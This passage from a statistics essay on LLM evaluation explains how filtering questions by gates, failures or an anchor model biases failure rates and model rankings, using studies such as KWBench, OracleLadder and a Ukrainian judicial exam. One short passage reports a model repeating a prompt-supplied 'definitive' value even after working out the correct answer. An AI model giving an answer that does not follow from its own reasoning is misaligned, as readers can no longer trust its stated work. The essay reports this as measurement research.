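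Pan and Pan's problems are short networks of integer operations in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. A model first tries to solve the original problem. In a separate prompt, it gets the same problem with one intermediate step replaced by a new value, for example a line that sets the third step to 12. A program computes the new correct answer, and the model "complies" if it gives that answer. The program can do this for every problem, so Pan and Pan could measure compliance whether or not the model had solved the original.

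| Model | Problems | Original right | Complied, all problems | Complied, original right | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | +1.6 (−3.4 to +6.6) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | +2.4 (−2.6 to +7.2) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | +7.4 (+4.3 to +10.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | +6.0 (+0.2 to +11.8) |

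The gaps are positive because the measured outcome is success. GLM-5.3 got both the original and the edited problem right in 299 of 1,000 cases, so the formula gives (0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515) / 0.515, or 7.4 percentage points.

Two of the four intervals include zero, and both come from the smaller runs. Pooled across the four models, the link between correctness and compliance is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.000001). The link is weaker but still visible without GLM-5.3 (p = 0.025). Two other models solved every original problem, so their gap was zero by definition. GLM-5.3 also showed no gap on a set of logic circuits, where it answered 99.5% correctly.

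Compliance is a fairly weak measure of faithfulness here. The edited problem comes in a new prompt, so compliance mostly shows whether the model can solve a second, closely related arithmetic problem, and doesn't show whether the reasoning written for the first problem produced the first answer. This weakness hardly matters for the selection gap, which would exist for any outcome that correctness predicts.

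#### How much of the gap difficulty explains

To see how much of the gap came from difficulty, Pan and Pan grouped the problems by the number of operations that an edit could change, from 1 to 11. Differences between these groups account for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap (interval about 27% to 69%), or 3.1 of the 7.4 points. The remaining 4.2 points come from within the groups, where problems have the same number of operations. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the share is 21.9%, but the interval runs from −39% to 112%, which is too wide for the estimate to be useful.

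The 42.8% is a statistical association that depends on the choice of measure. Grouping the same GLM-5.3 results by how far the edit moved the right answer gives a share of 26.6%. Operation count is also a poor measure of difficulty. GLM-5.3's accuracy on the original problems fell from 75% with one operation to 30% with eleven. Its compliance fell from 92% with one operation to 32% with seven, then rose to 55% with eleven.

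Reweighting removed even less of the gap. Pan and Pan gave more weight to correctly answered problems from groups in which correct answers were rare, just as each hard question counted five times in the earlier example. The gap fell from 7.4 to 5.7 points when they estimated the chance of a correct answer with a smooth curve, and to 4.8 when they used the actual rate in each group. The correction that worked perfectly in the invented example left about two thirds or more of a real gap. An evaluator who had measured compliance only on correct answers would not have known this.

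Some of the remaining gap may come from faults in the problems. GLM-5.3 failed a quarter of the original problems that had a single editable operation, which is surprising for a 2026 model that solved the logic circuits almost perfectly. The paper does not explain these errors. If ambiguous wording or a grading fault affected both versions of a problem, the model would fail both, which would add to the gap. Empty or unreadable responses account for little of the gap, since leaving them out lowered it only from 7.4 to 7.1 points for GLM-5.3.

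#### Whether shortcuts contributed

The paper also describes a collider, in which a model can get the right answer either by following its written reasoning or by taking a shortcut. The problems contained a planted value that a model could have copied, and this value matched the right answer about 70% of the time. The study detected no copying in the main runs. But its detector flagged copying only when a model explicitly mentioned the planted value or gave a wrong answer that matched it, so it would have missed a model that silently copied a correct value.

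In a separate test, the prompt told models to rely on a stated "definitive" value. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the stated value in all 12 problems where it was wrong, and in one of them it had already worked out the right answer. A filter for correct answers would remove all 12 cases, which are the clearest evidence that the model relied on the prompt.

In theory, the filter could rank two models in the wrong order. Pan and Pan compared a fixed reference model with about 40,000 hypothetical ones. When following the reasoning without a shortcut led to a right answer only 0.1% of the time, the order reversed for 41% of the hypothetical models. The share of reversals was below 4% when this success rate was 5%, and almost zero when it was 10%. Such reversals therefore seem unlikely, at least under the paper's assumptions.

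#### How common the filter is

Pan and Pan also examined 18 papers on faithfulness and related evaluations. The two clearest cases of filtering for correct answers are a search for shortcuts in solutions to Putnam mathematics competition problems and an analysis of which reasoning steps matter on MMLU. Both papers also include analyses without the filter. A third paper kept only the questions on which a model gave the same answer, right or wrong, with and without written reasoning. Several others averaged over all responses or used correct answers only to choose training examples. Pan and Pan picked the 18 papers for comparison, so we can't infer from their review how common the filter is in the field.

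They advise using every case whenever the outcome can be measured for every case. That would be too simple for a sub-question gate, because the ungated failure rate includes failures caused by missing knowledge. The equivalent would be to give the model the prerequisites it lacks and then count every question.

### Questions chosen because a model failed them

Some failures are also due to bad luck, so if an evaluator keeps only the questions that a model failed, the model will do better on a second attempt even if it has not changed. This effect is called *regression to the mean*.

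Wang and colleagues encountered this effect when they extended OracleLadder to MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They kept the problems that Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, had failed in all four attempts, and 35 of these had enough usable steps for the study. In eight new attempts at each problem, the same model solved 16 of the 35 at least once. It was right in 28 of the 280 new attempts (10%), compared with none of the 140 attempts used for selection.

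A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail four attempts in a row 66% of the time. It will then solve the problem at least once in eight further attempts 57% of the time. Solving 16 of the 35 problems is therefore about what one would expect if many of them were difficult for the model but not impossible. For this dataset, Wang and colleagues also report a stricter rule of three correct attempts out of eight, which only 3 of the 35 problems meet.

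The effect was much smaller on problems from AIME, a harder competition. Qwen3-8B had failed 38 of these in the same kind of screening. On the retest, it solved only 2 of them, with 3 correct attempts out of 304. Regression to the mean is strongest when the selected set contains many borderline problems, and most of the AIME problems were probably well beyond this model.

Selecting on passes causes the opposite error. The main OracleLadder set contains 354 problems that Qwen3-8B-Base failed in all eight attempts, even though it solved each step at least once in eight attempts. When Wang and colleagues retested the model, it failed at least one step in 48 of these problems and solved 76 of them in full. The retest allowed longer answers, which may explain many of the 76 solutions. But longer answers should also have made the steps easier, so some of the original step passes must have been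 lucky.

In both cases, the selection exaggerated the contrast between success on the parts and failure on the whole. A simple remedy is to choose the questions using one set of attempts and calculate the failure rate from another. The choice of model still matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues' screening of MATH500 would have kept 5 problems with gpt-oss-20b and 345 with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

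Evaluators can also deliberately select for real difficulty. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, favored grammar items that at least two of five models got wrong. It included 9% of the candidates that no model got wrong and 95% of those that four or five got wrong. Scores on the resulting test were close to chance. Based on model results on 541 items from outside the benchmark, *M-GATE* attributes those scores to the selection of items rather than to a general inability to detect errors.

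That conclusion is plausible, but the 541 comparison items are easier than the average candidate because they include only items that had tricked at most one of the five models. The difference between the two sets therefore overstates the effect of the selection. A random sample of all the candidates would have been a better comparison.

### What survey researchers found about dropping people

Survey researchers have a similar problem with people who misunderstand a question. In a typical experiment, different groups read different versions of a text and then answer a *manipulation check*, a question that shows whether they took in what they read. Researchers often drop the people who fail. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that did this. They show that dropping people who fail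 can bias the comparison between groups, because the version of the text can affect who passes.

Equal pass rates do not rule out this bias. Aronow and colleagues prove this with an imaginary population of three equally large types, none of whom is influenced by the text:

| Type | Outcome | Passes after version 1 | Passes after version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | No | Yes |
| Second | 0 | Yes | No |
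| Third | 0 | Yes | Yes |

Two thirds of the people pass in each group. Among those who pass, the average outcome is 0 with version 1 and 0.5 with version 2, so the text appears to have a large effect when it has none.

Aronow and colleagues found signs of the same problem when they repeated a survey about a nuclear or conventional strike on a terrorist weapons laboratory. Every version of the text gave the nuclear strike a 90% chance of success, and the conventional strike was given 90%, 70% or 45%. The original study dropped people who failed the check and reported that support for the nuclear strike rose steadily as the conventional strike's chance of success fell. When Aronow and colleagues kept everyone, support was practically the same at 70% and 45%. Many of the people who failed had called the fall to 70% a large difference instead of the expected "moderate", so the check had excluded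 them for a reaction that was part of the result.

The failure rates were similar in the 90% and 45% versions, at 6.4% and 7.5%, but women made up 25% of those who failed in the 90% version and 64% in the 45% version. Aronow and colleagues calculated the range of possible results for people who would pass the check whichever version they read. The ranges overlapped for all the versions, so the data could not fully distinguish the versions' results for these people.

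*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) reviewed 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals. In 35, the researchers selected or adjusted their data using a variable that the experiment could have changed. In about a quarter of the 75, they dropped cases or analyzed a subset based on such a variable.

Their own experiment shows how this can reverse an apparent effect. They told half of 1,182 respondents that Donald Trump had named a state judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support for keeping the judge in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. Among respondents who placed themselves close to the judge politically, however, it seemed to raise support by 0.26 points. The endorsement had made the judge look more conservative, so the respondents who felt close to her after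 hearing of it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without hearing of it.

A model's conditional failure rate under one set of conditions correctly describes the questions that passed the gate. Comparing two such rates can mislead when an evaluator reruns the gate with a new prompt or after further training, because different questions may pass. Even if the pass rate is 60% both times, the model may have lost some facts and recovered others, and the facts in the newly passing questions may be harder to combine than those in the questions that no longer pass.

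Aronow and colleagues recommend running the check before the experiment begins, so that the treatment cannot affect who passes. This restricts the result to people who can pass the check but keeps the comparison fair. With human subjects, however, earlier questions can change how people react to what follows, a problem that *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyzes.

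A model that gets every question in a fresh prompt has no memory of the gate, so evaluators can run the gate once under the original conditions, fix the set of questions, and then test the model on that set under both conditions with new attempts. If further training makes the model forget a fact, the resulting failures stay in the comparison, and retesting the sub-questions can identify them.

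## Comparing models that pass different questions

A better model can have a higher conditional failure rate than a worse one because it also passes the gate on harder questions. In the earlier example with 50 easy and 50 hard questions, the model passed the gate on all the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones. Suppose a stronger model passes it on all the easy questions and 40 of the hard ones. As before, a model that lacks a prerequisite always gets the whole question wrong.

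| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on easy questions that pass | 5 of 50 (10%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| Failures on hard questions that pass | 6 of 10 (60%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Conditional failure rate | 11 of 60 (18%) | 24 of 90 (27%) |
| Ungated failure rate | 51% | 34% |

The stronger model does better at both difficulty levels and gets 17 more questions right, but its conditional failure rate is about 8 percentage points higher. This happens because hard questions make up 44% of its gate-passing set and only 17% of the weaker model's. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

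### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to compare the models only on questions whose prerequisites both of them pass. Yang and colleagues call it misleading to compare success rates from different sets of queries, and they define a separate "comparative" measure to avoid this. If the stronger model here passes the prerequisites for all 60 questions whose prerequisites the weaker one passes, and then fails half of the 10 hard questions among them, it fails 9 of the 60 overall (15%), against 11 (18%) for the weaker model. The stronger model now has the lower failure rate, as it should.

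This comparison leaves out the 30 questions that only the stronger model passes, and most of the shared questions are easy. Adding models can only shrink the shared set, and one weak model can remove most of the hard questions. This can change the measured difference between two other models.

Comparing within difficulty levels keeps all the questions that each model passes. If both levels count equally, the weaker model fails 35% and the stronger one 29%. But the weaker model's rate on hard questions comes from only 10 answers, so changing one answer would move its 35% by 5 points. The evaluator also needs a good measure of difficulty. In the arithmetic study by Pan and Pan, operation counts explained less than half of the selection gap.

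Reporting the gate pass rate beside the conditional rate takes almost no extra work. Pan and Pan likewise ask evaluators to state which cases their results describe. If one model has a gate pass rate of 60% and a conditional rate of 18%, and another has 90% and 27%, a reader can see that the two conditional rates cover very different sets of questions, but can't tell which model is better at combining the sub-answers it gets right.

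An evaluator can also report the previous section's bounds for the whole benchmark, which are 11% to 51% for the weaker model and 24% to 34% for the stronger one. These bounds don't require a measure of difficulty, but they overlap, so the evaluator can't use them to rank the models.

### Bounds on the shared questions

*Principal stratification*, a method that the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin named in 2002, can give tighter bounds for the questions that both models pass. It deals with outcomes that exist only for some people, such as the well-being of patients who survive a trial. Comparing the survivors in each group can mislead, since the treatment may have kept some very ill patients alive.

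Principal stratification sorts people by what would happen to them under each treatment. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* describes four groups: people who would survive either way, only with the treatment, only without it, or in neither case. Only the first group would have a well-being outcome under both conditions. A comparison within this group is fair because the treatment cannot change which group a person belongs to.

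When two language models are compared, the choice of model corresponds to the treatment, and passing the gate corresponds to surviving. The first group then contains the questions that both models pass. Researchers often cannot tell which group a patient belongs to, because each patient receives only one treatment. Both models can answer the same question, however, so an evaluator with the individual results can look up which questions both passed. Bounds are useful mainly when a reader has only the published totals or when the models answered different random samples of questions.

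Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed bounds of this kind to study Job Corps, a US training program for disadvantaged young people. Wages exist only for people with jobs, and the program affected who had one. Lee assumed that the program could move people's employment in only one direction. If it only helps people into work, the employed people in the training group are those who would have had jobs anyway plus some extra ones. The difference in employment rates gives the share of extra people but doesn't identify them. Removing that share from the bottom of the group's wage distribution gives the highest possible average wage for those who would have had jobs anyway, and removing it from the top instead gives the lowest.

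The bounds on the program's effect on wages 90 weeks after its lottery were 4.2% and 4.3%, even though wages were missing for about 54% of people. The bounds are this narrow when the program barely changes the employment rate. After four years they were wider, from −3.7% to 11.2%. Filling in the missing wages with the most extreme plausible values gave a range from −75% to 80%.

The same calculation works for the two invented models if we assume that the stronger model passes the gate on every question where the weaker one does. The stronger model passes the gate on 90 questions, 60 of which are shared, so the share to remove is (0.90 − 0.60) / 0.90, or one third. Its failure rate on the shared questions could be anywhere from 0%, if all 24 of its failures were among the 30 extra questions, to 40% (24 of 60), if none were. The weaker model's 18% is within this range, so we cannot tell from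 the totals which model is better on the shared questions.

They could if the pass rates were closer. If the stronger model had passed 63 questions and failed 6 of them, its failure rate on the 60 shared questions would be between 5% and 10%, which is below 18%.

The assumption that one model passes everything the other passes is strong. Lee describes an alternative from Zhang and Rubin that doesn't need it. If two models pass 90 and 60 of 100 questions, they must share at least 50 passes. On the shared questions, the stronger model's failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 48%, and the weaker model's from 2% to 22%. This method gives no information unless the pass rates sum to more than 100%, and on difficult benchmarks they often don't.

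### KWBench and the claim that execution is equal

Maloo (2026) draws a conclusion about models in *KWBench* from conditional scores on different sets of tasks. The benchmark has 223 professional tasks that can mislead a model into solving the wrong problem. In one, a company receives a takeover offer with a 48-hour deadline and a demand for exclusivity. A weak answer only checks the price against the company's projected cash flows, while a good one also explains that a buyer who wants to prevent competing offers probably thinks the company is worth more than the offer.

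A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, checks each answer against 15 yes-or-no criteria. Five are mandatory and mainly test whether the answer recognizes the real problem. If the answer misses any of these, it scores zero. Otherwise it scores 0.40, plus up to 0.35 for five criteria about thoroughness and up to 0.25 for five about expert-level quality. Maloo ran each of 16 models three times and kept the run with the best total score. The table shows the eight models that together passed the most tasks.

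| Model | Tasks passed | Pass rate | Mean score, with zeros | Mean score on passed tasks | Share of optional credit on passed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 | 27.9% | 22.6% | 82.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 21.1% | 17.7% | 84.1% | 73.5% |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 45 | 20.4% | 16.8% | 82.3% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35 | 15.7% | 12.0% | 76.6% | 61.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 33 | 14.9% | 12.1% | 81.7% | 69.5% |
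| Kimi K2.5 | 32 | 14.3% | 11.3% | 78.7% | 64.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 31 | 13.9% | 11.1% | 79.7% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30 | 13.5% | 10.7% | 79.5% | 65.8% |

The pass rates differ by a factor of two, but the scores on passed tasks are all between 76.6% and 84.1%. Maloo infers that the models differ in which problems they recognize and hardly at all in how well they do the work afterwards.

The scores agree partly because the scoring formula gives every passed task at least 40%. The last column removes this floor, and the range grows from 7.5 points to 12.5. Including the next four models in the ranking widens it further. One of them, MiniMax M2.5, scored 71.7% on its passed tasks, which means it earned 53% of the optional credit.

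Selection could also explain why the conditional scores match. If a stronger model passes harder tasks, on which high scores are rarer, its average can equal that of a model that executes worse but passes easier tasks. KWBench also applies the gate to the same answer it scores for quality. An unusually careful attempt is more likely both to pass and to score well, so the gate can hide poor execution by giving the worst attempts a zero.

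The paper's best test of the inference compares Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the 26 tasks that both passed, where their mean scores were 81.6% and 81.9%. Because the tasks are the same, a difference in difficulty cannot mask a difference in execution. The totals imply that Opus averaged about 83% on the 35 tasks that only it passed, and GPT-5.4 about 87% on the 21 that only it passed, so neither model scored unusually well on the shared tasks.

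This is decent evidence that these two models execute about equally well on these tasks, but it supports little beyond that. With only 26 tasks, the comparison is imprecise. If the difference between the two models' scores typically varied by 15 points from task to task, the 95% interval would be about 6 points either way, and its 12-point width would exceed the 7.5-point spread among the eight models. The two models also had similar scores to begin with. A comparison of GPT-5.4 with Gemini 3.1 Pro on their shared tasks would be more informative.

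The shared tasks are also unusual. Maloo describes them as tasks where models don't need to recognize the problem or where the training data probably cover it well, such as questions about research methods. We may learn little from them about how the models would execute the more adversarial tasks if they recognized the problems in those tasks.

Results on the failed tasks, by contrast, suggest that execution does vary between models. On tasks that scored zero, Opus met about 60% of the thoroughness criteria, GPT-5.4 met 55%, and mid-ranking models met 40% to 50%. Opus led even though selection should favor the weaker models here, since their failed tasks include many that Opus passed. However, recognizing the problem probably also helps with some of these criteria. Comparing the ten optional criteria across all the tasks, without any gate, would be a much better test than the conditional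 scores. Maloo could do this because the judge checks all 15 criteria on every answer.

#### How different the passed tasks are

Opus and GPT-5.4 together passed 82 different tasks, and both passed 26 of them (32%). If their passes were unrelated, they would share about 13. All eight models passed only 2 tasks, and 44 tasks had just one model pass them, so restricting the comparison to questions that every model passed would leave too few to be useful. Lee's assumption also fails, because GPT-5.4 passed 21 tasks that the higher-ranking Opus did not.

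Maloo interprets the small overlap as a sign that models recognize different kinds of problems, but the overlap is probably small partly by chance. A model must meet all five criteria to pass a task, so one that met each criterion 77% of the time, independently, would pass only 27% of tasks. Two runs of that model could then pass rather different tasks. Maloo ran every model three times but does not report how much each model's runs overlap, which is the natural baseline for the 32%.

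The paper also supports its interpretation with pass rates by category, which run from 0% to 39% for tasks about strategic behavior and from 50% to 75% for ordinary professional work. These rates fit the share of tasks that at least one of the eight models passed, which was 50.7% across the benchmark. They can't be typical of a single model, since the best one passed only 27.9% overall. The contrast suggests that the strategic tasks are harder, but it doesn't show whether the models failed to recognize the problem or could not have solved it anyway. Maloo acknowledges that finding out would require rerunning the tasks with hints.

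### Questions chosen with an anchor model

If an anchor model is used to choose the questions, every model gets the same set, but the comparison then depends on the anchor. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this with 18 language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They trained simple classifiers on each model's internal representations and, for each model, removed the test examples that its classifiers usually got right.

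Most models scored 80% to 90% on one full test, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. After filtering with the strongest anchor model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. The ranking changed with the choice of anchor, and models that shared the anchor's pretrained base did especially badly. Phang and colleagues recognize that some of the reordering may be noise, because a few different answers can change the order of models with such close scores. The filter also disproportionately kept examples on which human annotators disagreed, so the rankings relied heavily on questions with debatable answers.

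#### A legal exam filtered against one model

Newer models show the same dependence on the anchor. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) uses 11,990 multiple-choice questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges, some of which can be answered from the options alone. One asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and two of the options are "minor everyday transactions" and "various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the legal phrase can pick the first without reading the question.

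To remove such items, Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only each item's four options, eight times in random orders, and dropped any item it answered correctly at least five times. This left 8,128 items. Haiku's accuracy without the question fell from 38% on the full set to 20% on the remaining items, below the 25% expected from guessing. Other models then answered the same items without seeing the questions.

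| Model | Right, from the options alone | Expected from its preferred positions | Excess in points, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the anchor) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

The third column corrects for a model's tendency to choose certain positions. Llama 3.1 8B chose option A 92% of the time, and A was right for 29% of the items, so it scored above 25% without using the content of the options. Of the 18 models other than Haiku, only the top four had an excess above 3.1 points. If GPT-5.6 guessed at random whenever it did not recognize the answer, it recognized the answer to about 35% of the items the filter kept.

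GPT-5.6 might have memorized the exam, which has been public since July 2024. Ovcharov tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for memorization by hiding one wrong option and asking the model to reproduce its wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close for 8.6% of the items tested and GPT-5.4 for 6.4%, but the models answered those items from the options alone no more often than the other items. Memorization therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the excess for these two models, though it is hard to rule out.

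The filter found real flaws, since 11 of 12 other models got between 52% and 79% of a sample of the rejected items right without seeing the question. But it caught the flaws that Haiku could exploit and missed many that stronger models could. It also disadvantaged models that resemble Haiku, because Haiku's preferred option tends to be wrong on the remaining items. Models that agreed more with Haiku's choices had a larger drop in accuracy from the rejected items to the accepted ones. The correlation was 0.89 across 12 models but 0.58 without Llama 3.1 8B, so the evidence for this pattern is fairly weak.

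Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting that fewer items will remain. The format of the questions may matter more than the filter. On a set of Swiss law questions with options such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 23% when shown only the options.

A benchmark of compound questions can go wrong in the same way, because a stronger model may find a shortcut that the anchor missed. The evaluator can keep the questions fixed but should check each new model for both shortcuts and missing prerequisites.

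#### Changing the anchor in OracleLadder

Wang and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the anchor. Screening with their original anchor, Qwen3-8B-Base, had cut 1,024 problems with usable steps to 731, of which 354 had at least two steps to test. They wanted an anchor of medium ability because a weak one would fail the steps and a strong one would solve most of the problems.

They then used each of their six models as the anchor in turn. From the 354 problems, they kept those where the anchor passed every step but failed the whole problem without help, which left between 156 and 236 problems per anchor. For each set, they ranked the other five models by how many problems each failed even with help, despite passing every step.

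They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the number of pairs of models in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average over all 15 pairs of anchors was 0.80, or 0.62 when the models had a shorter limit on their answers to the step tests. No pair of anchors had a negative value.

Each τ compares only four models, because neither anchor appears in its own ranking, so these averages are less precise than they look. Four models form six pairs, and one swap lowers τ from 1 to 0.67. An average τ of 0.80 means that 0.6 pairs out of six were in a different order on average, and 0.62 means about 1.1 pairs were. Many of the swaps involve near ties. For example, gpt-oss-20b had 102 such failures and DeepSeek-V3.1 had 99 with Qwen3-8B-Base as the anchor, but they had 89 and 91 with Llama-3.3-70B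 as the anchor. These two models had the fewest failures whichever of the other four was the anchor.

The rankings also use counts rather than conditional failure rates. DeepSeek-V3.1 passed every step in 264 of the 354 problems and gpt-oss-20b in 306, so fewer problems could add to DeepSeek's count. DeepSeek could therefore have a higher conditional failure rate even when the two counts are nearly equal.

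A more serious limitation is that every set comes from the 354 problems already selected using Qwen3-8B-Base. Problems that it solved outright, or whose steps it failed, were therefore excluded even when the test used another anchor. Three of the six models are also Qwen3-8B-Base and two further-trained versions of it. The test is reasonable evidence that the broad ranking is stable within these 354 problems. Wang and colleagues would have to repeat the screening on all 1,024 problems to find out whether a different anchor would have produced a different benchmark.

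## How few questions remain after the gate

The more facts a question requires, the less often a model passes the gate. If a model passes on 88% of single facts and the facts are independent, it passes on 77% of two-fact questions (0.88²) and 36% of eight-fact questions (0.88⁸).

To estimate a failure rate R to within ±m with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about 1.96² × R(1 − R) / m² questions that pass the gate. For a rate near 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 96 questions. If 36% of the eight-fact questions pass, the evaluator has to write about 267 to get 96 that do. A margin of 5 points would take four times as many.

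| Facts per question | Share passing, at 88% per fact | Questions to write | Share passing, at 75% per fact | Questions to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 124 | 56% | 171 |
| 4 | 60% | 160 | 32% | 303 |
| 6 | 46% | 207 | 18% | 539 |
| 8 | 36% | 267 | 10% | 959 |

The 75% columns are closer to Qwen3's results in *Composition Collapse*. Qwen3 answered 88% of the single-fact probes correctly, but the gate requires a correct answer to every paraphrase of a fact. Qwen3 passed the gate on 17 of the 30 two-fact questions and on 11 of the 120 questions in the eight-fact group, which includes 30 with eleven facts. Both counts fit a pass rate of about 75% per fact. Someone planning the benchmark from the 88% figure would have expected about 40 passing questions in that group.

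The multiplication is only a rough guide, because facts in the same question can be similarly hard. Suppose half the questions are about famous events, where a model gets each fact right 98% of the time, and half are about events where it gets each fact right 78% of the time. The average per fact is still 88%, but 49% of the eight-fact questions pass instead of 36%. Most of the additional questions are about famous events, so the larger sample is less representative.

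Sometimes no questions remain after the gate. Yu and colleagues wrote 50 compound questions about events from November 2024 or later, which the models could not have learned about in training. The best model got 33% of the single-fact probes right, but none of the four models passed the gate on any of the 50 questions, so no conditional failure rate can be calculated.

### Intervals for cells of 11 to 25 questions

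The table gives three kinds of 95% interval for the two-fact results in the main comparison of *Composition Collapse* and for Qwen3's result in the eight-fact group.

| Model and question length | Failures | Exact | Wilson | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, two facts | 0 of 17 | 0 to 20% | 0 to 18% | 0 to 0% |
| Qwen2.5, two facts | 3 of 25 | 3 to 31% | 4 to 30% | −1 to 25% |
| DeepHermes, two facts | 9 of 19 | 24 to 71% | 27 to 68% | 25 to 70% |
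| Qwen3, eight facts | 11 of 11 | 72 to 100% | 74 to 100% | 100 to 100% |

The exact interval excludes a true failure rate only if that rate would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one, in the same direction, with probability below 2.5%. For example, a model with a true failure rate of p gets all 17 questions right with probability (1 − p)¹⁷. This probability falls to 2.5% when p is 19.5%, which is therefore the interval's upper limit. Qwen3's perfect score is thus compatible with a true failure rate of one in six.

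The standard interval is the observed rate R plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(R(1 − R)/n). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for evaluations with many questions. With few questions, the interval can extend below zero, and it has no width when the answers are all right or all wrong.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to this method for small evaluations. In their simulations, the standard 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which never has zero width. They consider the exact interval safe but usually wider than necessary. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends Wilson intervals, but his software reports no statistics for fewer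 than 15 items. That seems too strict for a result like 11 failures out of 11, where the interval of 72% to 100% still excludes failure rates below 72%.

Yu and colleagues used the bootstrap, which draws new samples of the same size from the observed cases, with replacement, and measures how much the rate varies between them. If all 11 cases are failures, every new sample also consists of 11 failures, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, however few cases there are. Yet Yu and colleagues warn in a note that the bootstrap intervals for their two 100% cells are wider than 25 points either way, which an ordinary bootstrap cannot produce. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items because most of them were too narrow in his simulations.

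The count of 11 out of 11 is doubtful. In their breakdown by question type, Yu and colleagues report that Qwen3 failed 80% of five eight-fact interval questions, so it must have gotten one right. Elsewhere they give its overall failure rate as 92.3%, which would be 12 out of 13. The exact interval for that is 64% to nearly 100%. That one correct answer lowers the bottom of the interval by 8 points, even though the sample has two more questions.

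### Testing the difference between two models

DeepHermes and Qwen3 gave 36 answers to two-fact questions that passed the gate, and 9 were wrong, all from DeepHermes. If the two models had the same failure rate, all 9 failures would come from DeepHermes about once in 1,000 times. The two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test is also about 0.001.

The p-value is 0.016 for the difference between DeepHermes and Qwen2.5, and 0.26 for the difference between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Multiplying each p-value by three, a simple correction for making three comparisons, leaves the one for DeepHermes and Qwen2.5 just under 0.05. So there is good evidence that DeepHermes did worse than Qwen3, weaker evidence that it did worse than Qwen2.5, and no real evidence that Qwen3 did better than Qwen2.5.

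These calculations treat the models' answers as independent samples, although all three models faced the same 30 questions. A paired test would be better, since it also removes the differences between gate-passing sets. McNemar's test takes the questions where both models passed the gate and counts those that exactly one of them then failed. If the models are equally good, either model is equally likely to be the one that failed each of these questions.

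Qwen3 failed none of the two-fact questions, so the count is simply the number of shared questions that DeepHermes failed. If that number is b, the exact two-sided p-value is 2 × 0.5ᵇ. DeepHermes would need at least six such failures for the p-value to fall below 0.05. (Arawjo recommends a less conservative version of the test, which would require five.)

The published totals do not determine b. The two models passed the gate on 17 and 19 of the 30 questions, so the number that both passed is between 6 and 17. If it is 17, DeepHermes got the final answer wrong on at least 7 of them, and the p-value is at most 0.016. If it is 6, DeepHermes may have got none wrong. A paired test needs records showing, for each question, whether each model passed the gate and got the final answer right. Yu and colleagues have released case-level records, so it should be possible to run the test.

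Pairing also usually makes a comparison more precise. It reduces the variance of the difference by 2 Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where x_A and x_B are the two models' expected scores on a question. With the numbers from an example in Miller, this formula gives a reduction of half at a correlation of 0.5, although Miller reports a third. After a gate, some or all of this gain can disappear because the paired test drops every question where only one model passed the gate.

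A large difference can easily be noise when the groups are this small. Yu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 with an instruction to reason step by step, and report that failure in the eight-fact group fell by 25 points. That group had 30 failures in 37 questions without the instruction and 5 in 9 with it, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.19. In the four-fact group, failure fell from 69.8% of 53 questions to 39.3% of 28, which is much better evidence that the instruction helped.

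Under Miller's sample-size formula, detecting a 10-point difference between two models 80% of the time requires about 327 shared questions, assuming each model answers once, difficulty is evenly spread and the models' expected scores have a correlation of 0.5. If each model passes the gate on 36% of the eight-fact questions, the evaluator has to write about 910 to be left with 327 when both models pass on the same ones, and about 2,500 when their passes are independent.

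### A changing denominator and repeated facts

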